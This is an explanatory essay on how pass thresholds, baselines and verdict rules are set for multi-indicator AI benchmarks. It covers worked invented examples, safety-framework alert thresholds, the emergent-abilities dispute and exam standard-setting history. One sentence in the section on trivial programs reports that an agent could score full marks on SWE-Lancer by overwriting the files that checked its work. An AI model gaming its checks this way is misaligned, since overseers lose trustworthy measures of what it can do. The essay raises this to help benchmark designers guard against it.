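# Setting and testing pass thresholds in AI benchmarks with several indicators

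## What pass thresholds in a benchmark are and how they are used

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The result is a number, such as 61 of 100 tasks solved. Many people who consult benchmarks want to know something else, such as whether the system works at the level of an expert, or whether its developer can still rule out a dangerous ability. To answer such questions from a score, somebody has to decide what score is high enough. That score is called a pass threshold, or cut-off. A benchmark that measures several things at once may need a cut-off for each, and its designers then have to decide how to combine the separate passes into an overall result.

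An indicator is one measured component of a benchmark, with its own tasks and its own score. Designers use several when the property they want to measure is too broad for a single test. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) splits "agenticness", the degree to which a system behaves like an agent, into environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence, and collects existing metrics for each. One navigation metric measures how often an agent reaches its goal, giving less credit for a success the longer the agent's path was relative to the shortest one. An index of tool use awards 1 point for the best choice of tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for overlooking a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A tool index of 0.6 does not by itself show whether a system uses tools well enough for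 a given purpose.

Researchers interpret benchmark scores by comparing them with baselines, which are the scores of other systems or groups of people on the same tasks. The floor baseline is the score from guessing or running a trivial program. It is about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero on a test that requires working software. The reference baseline is the score of a system or human group whose ability researchers already know and which is relevant to the claim they want to make. For example, a score of 61 looks strong if practising specialists get 65 but weak if they get 98.

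A verdict rule, such as "at least four of five passed", turns the indicator results into an overall conclusion, the verdict. A verdict can have more than two values. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models against current Australian clinical policy, has a single score and three possible verdicts. Its rule uses the confidence interval around the leading model's score, which is the range of values that are plausible given the limited number of questions. Models pass if the whole interval lies above 95% and fail if it lies entirely below. Otherwise, the verdict is undecided. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 questions correctly (92.7%), with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. The benchmark's makers had raised the cut-off from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results. Comparing the score directly with the cut-off would give a pass at 90% and a fail at 95%, but the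 verdict is undecided at both cut-offs because the interval contains both.

### Three uses of a cut-off

At the lowest level, a cut-off can decide whether a system has completed a single task, which is necessary for reporting the share of tasks completed when tasks earn partial credit, as many do. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent software and model on 77 everyday requests, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A language model acting as judge scores each part of the result from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning partial fulfilment. A task passes if the weighted average reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. Of the 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed, and the two best combinations passed 54.55% of their tasks. The 85% threshold sets a standard for overall quality, and the minimum of 3 prevents a good itinerary from making up for a missing budget, although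 a task with a half-finished budget can still pass.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks, is stricter and counts a task as completed only if the system fully satisfies every scoring checkpoint. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 24.0% of the tasks that annotators expected to take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those they expected to take 163 minutes or more. That zero is hard to interpret on its own, because a run that misses one checkpoint counts the same as a run that achieves nothing.

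A threshold can also be based on human performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, converts graded scores into success or failure with a separate cut-off for each task. For the tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine learning research problems, the cut-off is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours. This gives "completed" the fairly definite meaning of doing at least as well as these people typically did in a working day. The 85% threshold in EverydayBench is not based on human scores like these, though Huang and colleagues do check how their results change with other thresholds.

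Cut-offs also sort whole systems into levels. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a scale of autonomy that runs from AAI-0, narrow systems that need human oversight at every step, to AAI-4, which he labels AGI (artificial general intelligence) and describes as sustained self-improvement across diverse tests. He groups tests, which he calls batteries, into families of ability such as reasoning, planning and tool use. Each level has a "level gate" with one cut-off per family. Write F(π, f) for the score of agent π in family f, and θ(f, ℓ) for the cut-off of that family at level ℓ. The agent holds level ℓ only if

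F(π, f) ≥ θ(f, ℓ) for every family f,

and only if this remains true when evaluators vary the tests and their environments within set limits. One weak family is enough to hold an agent down, however strong it is elsewhere. The score F(π, f) is also the agent's result on its worst battery in the family, which has an odd consequence. Adding a new battery to a family can lower an agent's level and can never raise it, so the level depends in part on how many tests people have thought to include.

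*The Geometry of Benchmarks* gives no numerical value for any θ and analyses no data. The numbers are in a companion paper, Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which has ten indicators, or "axes". He rescales each raw result so that 0 is usually the performance of a well-tuned agent built on one language model, and 1 is the performance of an expert team or the ceiling of the test. A score of 0 is therefore well above what a trivial program would achieve. For planning, the cut-offs are 0.5 at AAI-2, 0.7 at AAI-3 and 0.90 at AAI-4; for generality, they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.90 at the same levels. Generality is the share of task families in which the agent's average quality clears another cut-off, so reaching a level can depend on two layers of cut-offs.

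Chojecki presents these values as defaults that particular domains may tighten over time. He gives no measurement or argument for why planning at AAI-3 should need 0.7 rather than 0.6. His table and written definitions also do not quite match. The written definition of AAI-2 requires a week of self-improvement in at least one domain and stable performance without human repairs. It does not mention planning, but the table requires a planning score of 0.5. A self-improving system with a planning score of 0.4 could therefore meet the written definition while falling below the table's threshold.

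The third use is to trigger safeguards. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, every member firm has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Such frameworks call for extra safeguards once a model is capable enough to enable serious harm without them. Here, passing means that the model may be dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a risky decision, while one that is too strict can needlessly hold back a useful model and undermine the evaluation's credibility when a real danger appears.

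### The threshold in words and the number that stands in for it

The difference between a capability threshold and a cut-off is usually easier to see in safeguard frameworks than in the other two uses. A capability threshold is a level of ability described in words, while a cut-off is a score. Reaching the cut-off is only evidence that a system has reached that level of ability.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical capability levels in words. A model reaches the level for cyber attacks if it gives sufficient "uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition can't be run as a test, so Google also sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert assessment. These thresholds are meant to give warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

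A model can meet an alert threshold without reaching the critical level. In tests for Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a cybersecurity benchmark and none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish. Google recorded the alert threshold as met and the critical level as not reached. These findings are consistent because the alert threshold is meant to give early warning. Anyone with the challenges could recount the solutions, but the finding about the critical level is harder to check because it also rests on Google's own analysis of how attacks cause harm and what they cost. The later version of the framework also allows Google to change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, while leaving the definition of the critical level unchanged, if Google judges the risk acceptable and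 the model still far from the critical level.

Educational testing has used the same distinction for decades. In a 2002 article in The Bar Examiner on licensing examinations for lawyers, the measurement theorist Michael Kane separates the performance standard, a description of the competence that the test's purpose requires, from the passing score, a point on the score scale. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training text from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), quotes an earlier formulation in which Kane calls the performance standard the "conceptual version" and the passing score the "operational version" of the same thing. In Kane's example, most people would accept that a lifeguard must be able to swim out some distance and bring back an unconscious person, but they may disagree about how far and how fast the lifeguard must swim and how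 heavy a person they must be able to bring back.

Kane considers a vague description a more serious problem than an imprecise number. Some imprecision is tolerable if the description is clear, but without a clear description there is nothing for the number to approximate. The number still matters. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered its threshold for being overweight from a body mass index of 28 to 25, because of evidence linking higher weight to illness, and 29 million more Americans were classified as overweight as a result.

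Gekker and colleagues use "capability threshold" more loosely, to mean a test score, a count of software flaws found from a given list, or a phrase like "high-school level". Their running example starts with a decision maker who fears that AI could enable software developers with no security training to attack the critical infrastructure where they work. Gekker and colleagues narrow this fear to the ability to spread from one machine to others inside a network while running malicious code, and then to a system that can write code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time. The 10% is an illustrative assumption that they do not argue for.

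They say a good threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the threat in question, and that experts who look at the results should be able to agree whether the system has crossed it. They also want any argument about where the threshold lies to happen at the design stage, before there are results. These requirements conflict somewhat. A numerical threshold is easy to measure and agree on, but its link to the threat has to be defended. If the threshold is instead a written description of severe harm, the link is built in, but two experts can read the same test results and disagree about whether the system meets the description.

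### An invented benchmark

The following table shows an invented benchmark with invented figures, because published benchmarks rarely report every number needed to work through a verdict from start to finish. The benchmark has five indicators, A to E, with 100 tasks each, so the score on each indicator is the number of tasks solved.

| Indicator | Trivial program | Experts | Cut-off | System X | Result for X |
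|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 | 66 | 73 | pass |
| B | 20 | 70 | 60 | 61 | pass |
| C | 5 | 65 | 53 | 44 | fail |
| D | 15 | 85 | 71 | 74 | pass |
| E | 25 | 75 | 65 | 67 | pass |

The trivial program's scores are the floor baseline, and the experts' scores are the reference baseline. Each cut-off is 0.8 of the way from the floor to the reference, so the cut-off for A is 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 66. A system passes an indicator if it scores at or above the cut-off. Under the verdict rule, it passes overall if it passes at least four of the five indicators. System X falls nine tasks short of the cut-off on C but passes the other four indicators, so it passes overall.

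Because the baselines differ between indicators, the same score can pass on one indicator and fail on another. X passes B with a score of 61, which would have been a fail on A, D or E.

X has already failed one indicator, the most that the rule allows, so it would fail the benchmark if it failed any other. It passed the remaining four by 7 tasks on A, 1 on B, 3 on D and 2 on E. If X solved 59 tasks on B in a second run, two fewer than before, it would fail overall. X could also have failed with the same scores if the designers had recruited stronger experts, set the cut-offs at a larger fraction than 0.8, or required all five passes instead of four.

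## Deciding whether a cut-off is needed

A cut-off is needed only if someone would act differently depending on whether System X passes, such as a company deciding whether to use it or a developer deciding whether to add safeguards. A researcher measuring how much a model has improved since last year doesn't need one. Michael Kane, who distinguished performance standards from passing scores, advised examiners to ask whether they need a passing score before choosing a method for setting one. Cizek quotes this advice in the NCME training text and remarks that people seldom consider it.

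### What each mistake costs

Take a developer who must decide whether to add safeguards to a model that may be able to carry out serious cyber attacks. Let p be the probability that the model has this capability, given the test results and everything else the developer knows. If the developer adds safeguards and the model lacks the capability, the developer has acted needlessly, at a cost C1, which might consist of a delayed release and some harmless requests refused. If the developer adds none and the model has the capability, the cost is C2. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1, and that of not acting is p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

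p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If missing a danger is nine times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 1% if missing a danger is 99 times as bad.

Doctors face the same choice when a diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's rule that a doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B, the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, corresponds to C2, and H, the net harm of treating one who does not, corresponds to C1. B covers only the harm that treatment would prevent, and C2 likewise covers only the damage that safeguards would prevent. If safeguards would stop only half of the damage, a ratio of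 C2 to C1 of 9 falls to 4.5, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice, which can happen when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. Wording a capability threshold in terms of expected harm, as Google does for cyber attacks, can lead to a similar error. An evaluator who has already accounted for the chance of an attack when estimating p should not also reduce C2 for that chance.

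The rule also works for useful capabilities, but there a wrong pass is often worse than a wrong fail, the reverse of the case of the developer worried about cyber attacks. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use a system that drafts discharge letters. If relying on an incompetent system would do four times as much harm as doing without a competent one, the hospital should use the system only if the probability that it is competent is above 80%. A score high enough to trigger safeguards may therefore be far too low to justify relying on the system, so a benchmark that serves both decisions needs two cut-offs.

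To turn a threshold for p into a cut-off on a score, evaluators need to know how often systems with and without the capability reach that score. Suppose 80% of systems with the capability solve at least 60 of 100 tasks, only 10% of those without it do, and the developer puts p at 20% before testing. A score of 60 or more raises p to 67%, and a lower score cuts it to 5%. If the threshold for p is 10%, the developer adds safeguards only in the first case, so the cut-off at 60 affects the decision. If the threshold is 1%, the developer adds safeguards whatever the score and might as well skip the test. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has two thresholds for this reason. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the higher one, and test only patients in between.

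Much more evidence is needed when a danger is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to tests in which evaluators send a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a needless delay and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. An acceptable model is assumed to give harmful answers half as often as an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, the regulator can approve the model after 915 prompts with no harmful answers. At 1 in 1,000 the number is 9,204, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 92,097. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so even a cut-off of zero harmful answers, the strictest possible, would be too lenient on it for the two rarer dangers.

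Kaur writes that this way of setting the required evidence is not arbitrary. That is fair once someone has decided how bad each kind of error would be, but people disagree about this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses when an AI company should have to undergo an outside audit, acknowledges that some stakeholders may be more willing to accept needless audits and others more willing to accept missed dangers.

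Shepard (1980), in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, expected decision makers to know which mistake was worse but not whether it was 1.5 or 3 times as bad. She urged them to try several ratios, such as 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, and see whether the decision changes. Those two ratios put the threshold for p at 33% and 25%, so the choice between them matters only if the evidence puts p between those values. It is often easier to start with the evidence and find the break-even ratio, at which the decision changes. If the evidence puts p at 5%, that ratio is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Two people who think a missed danger is 50 times and 500 times as bad as needless safeguards can then agree to add safeguards, because both ratios are above 19 to 1.

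### What a cut-off hides

Where no decision depends on the result, benchmark makers should publish the score itself, with the baselines needed to interpret it. Shepard made this distinction for school tests. A licensing board has to pass or fail each candidate, but someone evaluating a teaching programme does not, and loses information by sorting the pupils into two groups. Most comparisons between AI models resemble the second case. Publishing the score also lets different users, such as a hospital and a hobbyist, set their own cut-offs according to how much harm errors would cause them.

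A cut-off can hide how close two systems are. Suppose the invented benchmark also includes a System Y, which scores 65, 59, 52, 70 and 64, one task short of passing each indicator. Y passes none of the five indicators and X passes four, although Y solves 310 of the 500 tasks and X solves 319. If an update lets Y solve one more task on each indicator, it passes all five, but its total of 315 is still four below X's. Anyone who saw only the passes would think that Y had gone from much worse than X to better than X.

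Pass rates distort progress in a similar way. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the average rises by 0.2 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread). With a cut-off at the old average, the pass rate rises from 50.0% to 57.9%, or 7.9 points. With a cut-off two standard deviations higher, the same improvement in scores raises the pass rate from 2.3% to 3.6%, or 1.3 points. The scores could be those of pupils or of tasks with partial credit, like those in EverydayBench, where a task has to reach 85% to pass.

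The No Child Left Behind Act judged American schools by the percentage of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that these percentages misrepresent trends, gaps between groups and changes in those gaps, because all three depend on where the cut-off lies.

Pass rates can make the gap between two groups appear to widen and then narrow even when both improve at the same pace. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their averages are half a standard deviation apart. When the stronger group's average is one standard deviation below the cut-off, 15.9% of that group and 6.7% of the other pass, a gap of 9.2 points. The gap grows to 19.1 points when the stronger group's average reaches the cut-off, then falls to 15.0 points when that average is one standard deviation above it. If the groups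 were task scores from two developers' models, someone following the pass rates would think that one developer was pulling ahead and then that the other was catching up.

Cut-offs also make it harder to compare indicators. Shepard describes a school where 10% of pupils fail reading and 35% fail mathematics. The failure rates do not show whether the teaching is better in reading or the reading cut-off is more lenient. Similarly, without the scores and baselines, readers cannot tell whether System X failed indicator C because it is weaker there or because the cut-off is stricter.

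### The dispute over sudden abilities

This effect was central to a well-known argument about AI progress. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which appear suddenly once model size or computing power passes a certain point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the metric.

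Suppose a correct answer has ten words, and a model gets each word right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, the model gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. This rises to 11% at 80% per word, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. A researcher who counts only fully correct answers sees scores near zero for a long time and then a steep rise, even if the accuracy per word has climbed steadily.

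*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the pass rate as P(Z > τ), the probability that a graded score Z exceeds a cut-off τ. If scores improve steadily from far below τ, the pass rate stays near zero at first, climbs steeply as typical scores reach τ, and then levels off.

When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous metrics, they found mostly smooth curves. They allowed that some jumps might be genuine, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they also did not tell researchers to give up all-or-nothing metrics. Such a metric can suit programming tasks, because someone who needs a working program may have no use for one that is 90% correct.

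Later work found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models at successive stages of training on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. On a question with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, and one that is certain of the right answer scores 0. All three measures improved markedly only once the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain that pattern, because two of the three measures give partial credit.

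*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) partly reconciles the two sides. Models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, can fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without, and the chance of landing in the cluster with the ability changes gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model of each size may therefore see a sudden jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists such two-cluster results among the discontinuities that remain under continuous metrics.

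If the scores form two well-separated clusters, any cut-off in the gap between them gives the same passes and fails, so the exact number hardly matters. Benchmark makers can check for a gap by plotting the scores before they choose a cut-off, but they should not count on finding one. Shepard thought all-or-nothing mastery plausible only for very narrow skills, such as adding single digits, and most benchmarks with several indicators cover much more than that. Even a clear gap shows only that two groups differ, and the upper group may still be too weak for the purpose.

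### The 1978 dispute over exam standards

If a decision does require a cut-off and the scores have no gap, somebody has to pick a point on a continuous scale. The education researcher Gene Glass thought nobody could do this well. In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), he concluded that every attempt he knew of was "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". His argument started a dispute among measurement specialists when a journal published it in 1978.

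Part of his case was that experts chose pass marks without regard to the difficulty of the questions. He had met one expert who always required two-thirds of the answers to be correct because he was "a sort of 'liberal guy'", and others who preferred 70% or 90%. But difficulty can vary greatly even between questions meant to check the same skill. On two questions from a standard reading test, both meant to check whether pupils could recognise the same letter combination, 56% of second-grade pupils correctly marked the word "firm" and 88% correctly marked "girl". An 80% requirement would be much harder to meet on a test full of questions like the first than on one full of questions like the second.

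More careful methods did not reassure Glass. In a study by Andrew and Hecht, eight judges set the pass mark for a professional exam at 69% of the questions using one method of collecting expert judgements, and at 46% using another. Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher mark and 63% at the lower. He had to assume that the average candidate answered half the questions correctly, which may be too low for a professional exam. But Shepard cites a surgery exam in which one such method failed 23% of the candidates and another failed 46%, so the choice of method can change the pass rate considerably even without Glass's assumption.

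Glass also objected to using a formula to find the cut-off that minimises the total harm from mistakes. The formula can do this only after somebody has decided how much harm each kind of mistake does. For a school test, that might mean weighing the harm of failing a pupil who would have graduated from college against that of passing one who would drop out. That decision is arbitrary, so the method still involves an arbitrary choice, made at the end.

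Glass had criticised James Popham's writing on performance standards, and Popham replied that setting a standard takes judgement but need not be capricious. Shepard describes the debate as one about two meanings of "arbitrary", only one of which implies thoughtlessness. A judge who gives a burglar 18 months, when the law allows one to three years, has used discretion and can explain the choice, whereas nobody could defend the same sentence if it had been drawn from a hat.

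Popham and others added that flawed standards are better than none. Glass had already rejected this view, which he had heard from the philosopher Michael Scriven, and had given an example of a new standard that did harm. In 1975, a Florida school district stopped defining intellectual disability as an IQ below 75 and instead required a child to fall below the cut-offs on several indicators at once. Few children met this rule, so large numbers moved into regular classes whose teachers had neither the training nor the materials for them. After a chaotic month, the district went back to the old definition.

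Shepard accepts the case for flawed standards on two conditions: people will make pass-fail decisions with or without the test, and the benefits of the standard outweigh the harm from the mistakes it causes. Leaderboards usually don't meet the first condition, but decisions about safeguards do, because a developer who releases a model has decided about its safeguards one way or another.

She also denied that careful judgement refutes Glass, and she seems right about this. Cizek defines standard setting as the proper following of a rational set of rules, by analogy with due process in law. In Andrew and Hecht's study, the judges followed two such sets of rules and arrived at cut-offs 23 points apart. A sound procedure rules out carelessness, but another sound procedure may still give a quite different number.

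Still, Glass's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. On indicator A of the invented benchmark, the trivial program scores 10 and the experts score 80. A cut-off of 8 would let the trivial program pass and a cut-off of 95 would fail the experts, so there are good reasons against both. Ruling out such values leaves a range of reasonable ones. No measurement shows that 66 is right and 65 wrong, but a choice within that range is the kind of discretion Popham had in mind.

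Glass himself proposed judging schools by whether their results rise or fall. This suits a school that can adjust its teaching a little every year, but it is not much help to a developer who has to decide before release whether a model needs safeguards. He also admitted that it still requires deciding how large a change is enough, which means setting a cut-off.

These arguments suggest that, to justify a cut-off, its makers need to name the decision it serves and say how serious each mistake would be. Otherwise, Glass's preference for no cut-off stands. They also need to tie the number to measured performance on the same tasks, because of cases like "firm" and "girl". And they should find out who would pass before they adopt the cut-off, which the Florida district evidently did not do.

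Shepard retells a story in which Georgia made a similar mistake with an exam for teachers. Officials set the pass mark at the least that anyone could know, then lowered it by three standard errors to be safe. Too few teachers passed to fill the vacancies, so officials replaced the standard with one that produced enough teachers. The pass mark then depended on the number of vacancies instead of what a teacher needs to know.

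Finally, the makers should show that the verdict would be the same at every cut-off their reasons allow. If any cut-off from 60 to 70 would be reasonable, a system that scores 85 passes at all of them, so it does not matter that nobody can justify 66 in particular. Glass's objection is fair for a system that scores 66, because whether it passes depends on a choice within that range that nobody can justify.

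## Choosing and measuring the baselines

The cut-offs in the invented benchmark would have been different if its makers had written a cleverer trivial program or recruited students instead of experts. Benchmark makers should choose baselines to fit the claim they want to make about a system, because each kind of baseline supports a different claim.

### Chance and trivial programs

The most modest claim about a system is that it does better than guessing. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gets 25 right on average, but it gets 30 or more right about 15% of the time, so a score of 30 is weak evidence of any ability.

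A score well above chance may still mean little, because simple rules can beat guessing. If the answer to 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions is "no", a program that always answers "no" scores 70% without reading them. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a platform for testing agents on Atari video games, reported scores for several trivial players, including one that acted at random and one that repeated whichever single action scored highest in that game.

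For agents that carry out tasks, the simplest baseline is a program that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of one on τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can serve the customers of an airline or a shop while following company rules. Some customers want something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent passes these tasks if the company's database is unchanged at the end, so a program that does nothing passes them. The do-nothing program passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed 35% of the airline tasks.

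GPT-4o's score of 35% can't support a claim of competence, because a program that ignores every customer scores 38% and would pass any cut-off at or below that. GPT-4o wasn't necessarily worse at customer service than this program, since it may have handled some of the feasible requests well and made forbidden changes on others. Scoring the impossible requests separately would fix most of this problem.

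The floor also depends on which trivial programs the evaluators think of. Zhu and colleagues tried another trivial program, which outputs everything in the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks check only whether the reply contains certain text. It is therefore sensible to try several trivial programs and use the highest score as the floor. If the floor equals the maximum score, no cut-off can make the indicator useful. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job by overwriting the files that checked its work.

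### Known-negative and known-positive cases

The do-nothing program is a known-negative case, meaning a system that plainly lacks the ability being tested. A known-positive case is a system that plainly has it. If a known-negative case passes or a known-positive case fails, the indicator or its cut-off is wrong. Evaluators can run both kinds before they test any system whose ability is in doubt.

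A known-positive case can be a person or a program. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver that completes each task correctly, to show that the task is possible and that correct solutions pass. Without such checks, broken tasks can stay in a benchmark. The same team found that in OSWorld, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since OSWorld's release. If nobody can pass those 13, the highest possible score on the Chrome tasks is 72%, and a cut-off of 80% would fail even a system that completed every working task.

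Very easy cases reveal only gross errors. A program that does nothing will fail almost any test of finding new security flaws, so its failure doesn't show that the test measures what it should. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model may complete such a task by remembering a solution from its training data or by finding one online. A more useful known-negative case would be a program that can only look up published flaws. If it passes, the indicator measures recall or search, and a high score is little evidence that a model can discover new flaws.

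Researchers have also used baselines to check a model where nobody can observe the right answer. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a system is conscious from 206 indicators, interpreted under 13 different views of consciousness. They ran the model on language models from 2024 and on humans, chickens and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts. Each started at a probability of one in six, or about 17%. With all the views weighted equally, the median estimate fell to 0.6% for ELIZA and 8% for the language models, and rose to 47% for chickens and 85% for humans.

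ELIZA is a good negative case because it famously made people believe it understood them, so a method that gave too much weight to conversation would probably have rated it highly. The human case is a weaker test. Shiller and colleagues supplied the indicator answers for humans and ELIZA themselves, and they suggest that a low result for humans under one view may be a reason to doubt that view. That may be right, but a known-positive case does little to test a model if a poor result can be taken as evidence against the view instead.

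### Earlier and freely available models

An earlier model is a suitable baseline for testing whether a new one has improved. If the earlier model is freely available, the comparison can also show how much a new release would add to what people can already do. Gekker and colleagues mention this as one way to set a threshold for dangerous capabilities, using what threat actors can do now as the baseline. If anyone can download a model that solves 50 of 100 attack tasks, a new model that solves 48 probably adds little, at least on tasks of that kind.

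A comparison between a new model and a baseline model is fair only if evaluators run both with the same tools and number of attempts. An old baseline score obtained with weaker agent software makes the new model's advance look larger than it is.

A baseline set by the best freely available model rises as better models become freely available. Suppose a developer accepts any model that solves at most 8 more attack tasks than this baseline, and each accepted model then becomes freely available. After five releases, the score can be 40 tasks higher even though every model passed. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping one old model as a fixed baseline and rerunning it whenever the tasks or tools change.

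### Novices, professionals and record holders

Claims about human-level performance need a human baseline, but people's performance varies enormously. One example is Atari games, a standard test for learning agents in the 2010s. Researchers usually score agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. Rainbow, an agent from 2018, had a median score of about 200% across the games, and results like this led to claims that agents were superhuman.

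Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the usual human baseline with the world record for the 58 games where they could find one. Rainbow's median normalized score fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. Measured against the usual human baseline, the record holders had a median of about 4,400%.

Scores from a single game, Alien, show why the gap is so large. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives scores of 228 for random play, 7,128 for an ordinary gamer and 251,916 for the record holder. An agent called MuZero scored 56,835. Its improvement over random play was 820% of the gamer's, but only 22% of the record holder's.

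Researchers describe the usual human player differently. Toromanoff and colleagues write of a beginner, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) has "professional game testers". The player's practice time is more informative than either label. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the player had only two hours with each game, so both descriptions are defensible, since a professional tester can still be new to a particular game.

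Whether to use world records as the baseline depends on the claim being tested. The record suits the claim that an agent plays better than any person ever has, and the two-hour player suits the claim that it plays better than a newcomer. The ordinary gamer averages 13% on the record scale, so a cut-off at the record would fail nearly all humans. An agent can beat the two-hour player long before it beats the record. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presented an agent that beat the usual human score in all 57 games tested. The agent in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) later averaged 11,236% on the usual scale but 76.67% on the record scale. It broke the record in Alien but reached about a tenth of it in Asteroids.

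Exams have plenty of human scores, but it is hard to decide whose to use. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez compared the same score with those of several groups of candidates.

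| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | not estimated |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The February group is weak because many of its members are repeating the exam after failing in July. The candidates who passed are the relevant group for a claim about lawyers, since the others can't practise. Some of these percentiles are estimates based on statistical assumptions, but the overall pattern is clear enough. GPT-4 did about as well as a typical new lawyer on the exam overall, but much worse on the essays, which are probably closer to a lawyer's daily work than multiple-choice questions are.

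### Comparing each piece of work with a professional's

An exam score doesn't show whether anyone would pay for a system's work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests this more directly, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each project includes the original brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The recruited freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, an online marketplace, so they were experienced, though not necessarily leaders in their fields.

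Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's. The system passes a project if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects the system passes.

In October 2025 the best rate was 2.5%, from an agent called Manus. By July 2026 it had reached 16.1%, according to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If the professionals' work and the evaluators' standards stayed the same, the rise reflects better AI work rather than an easier comparison.

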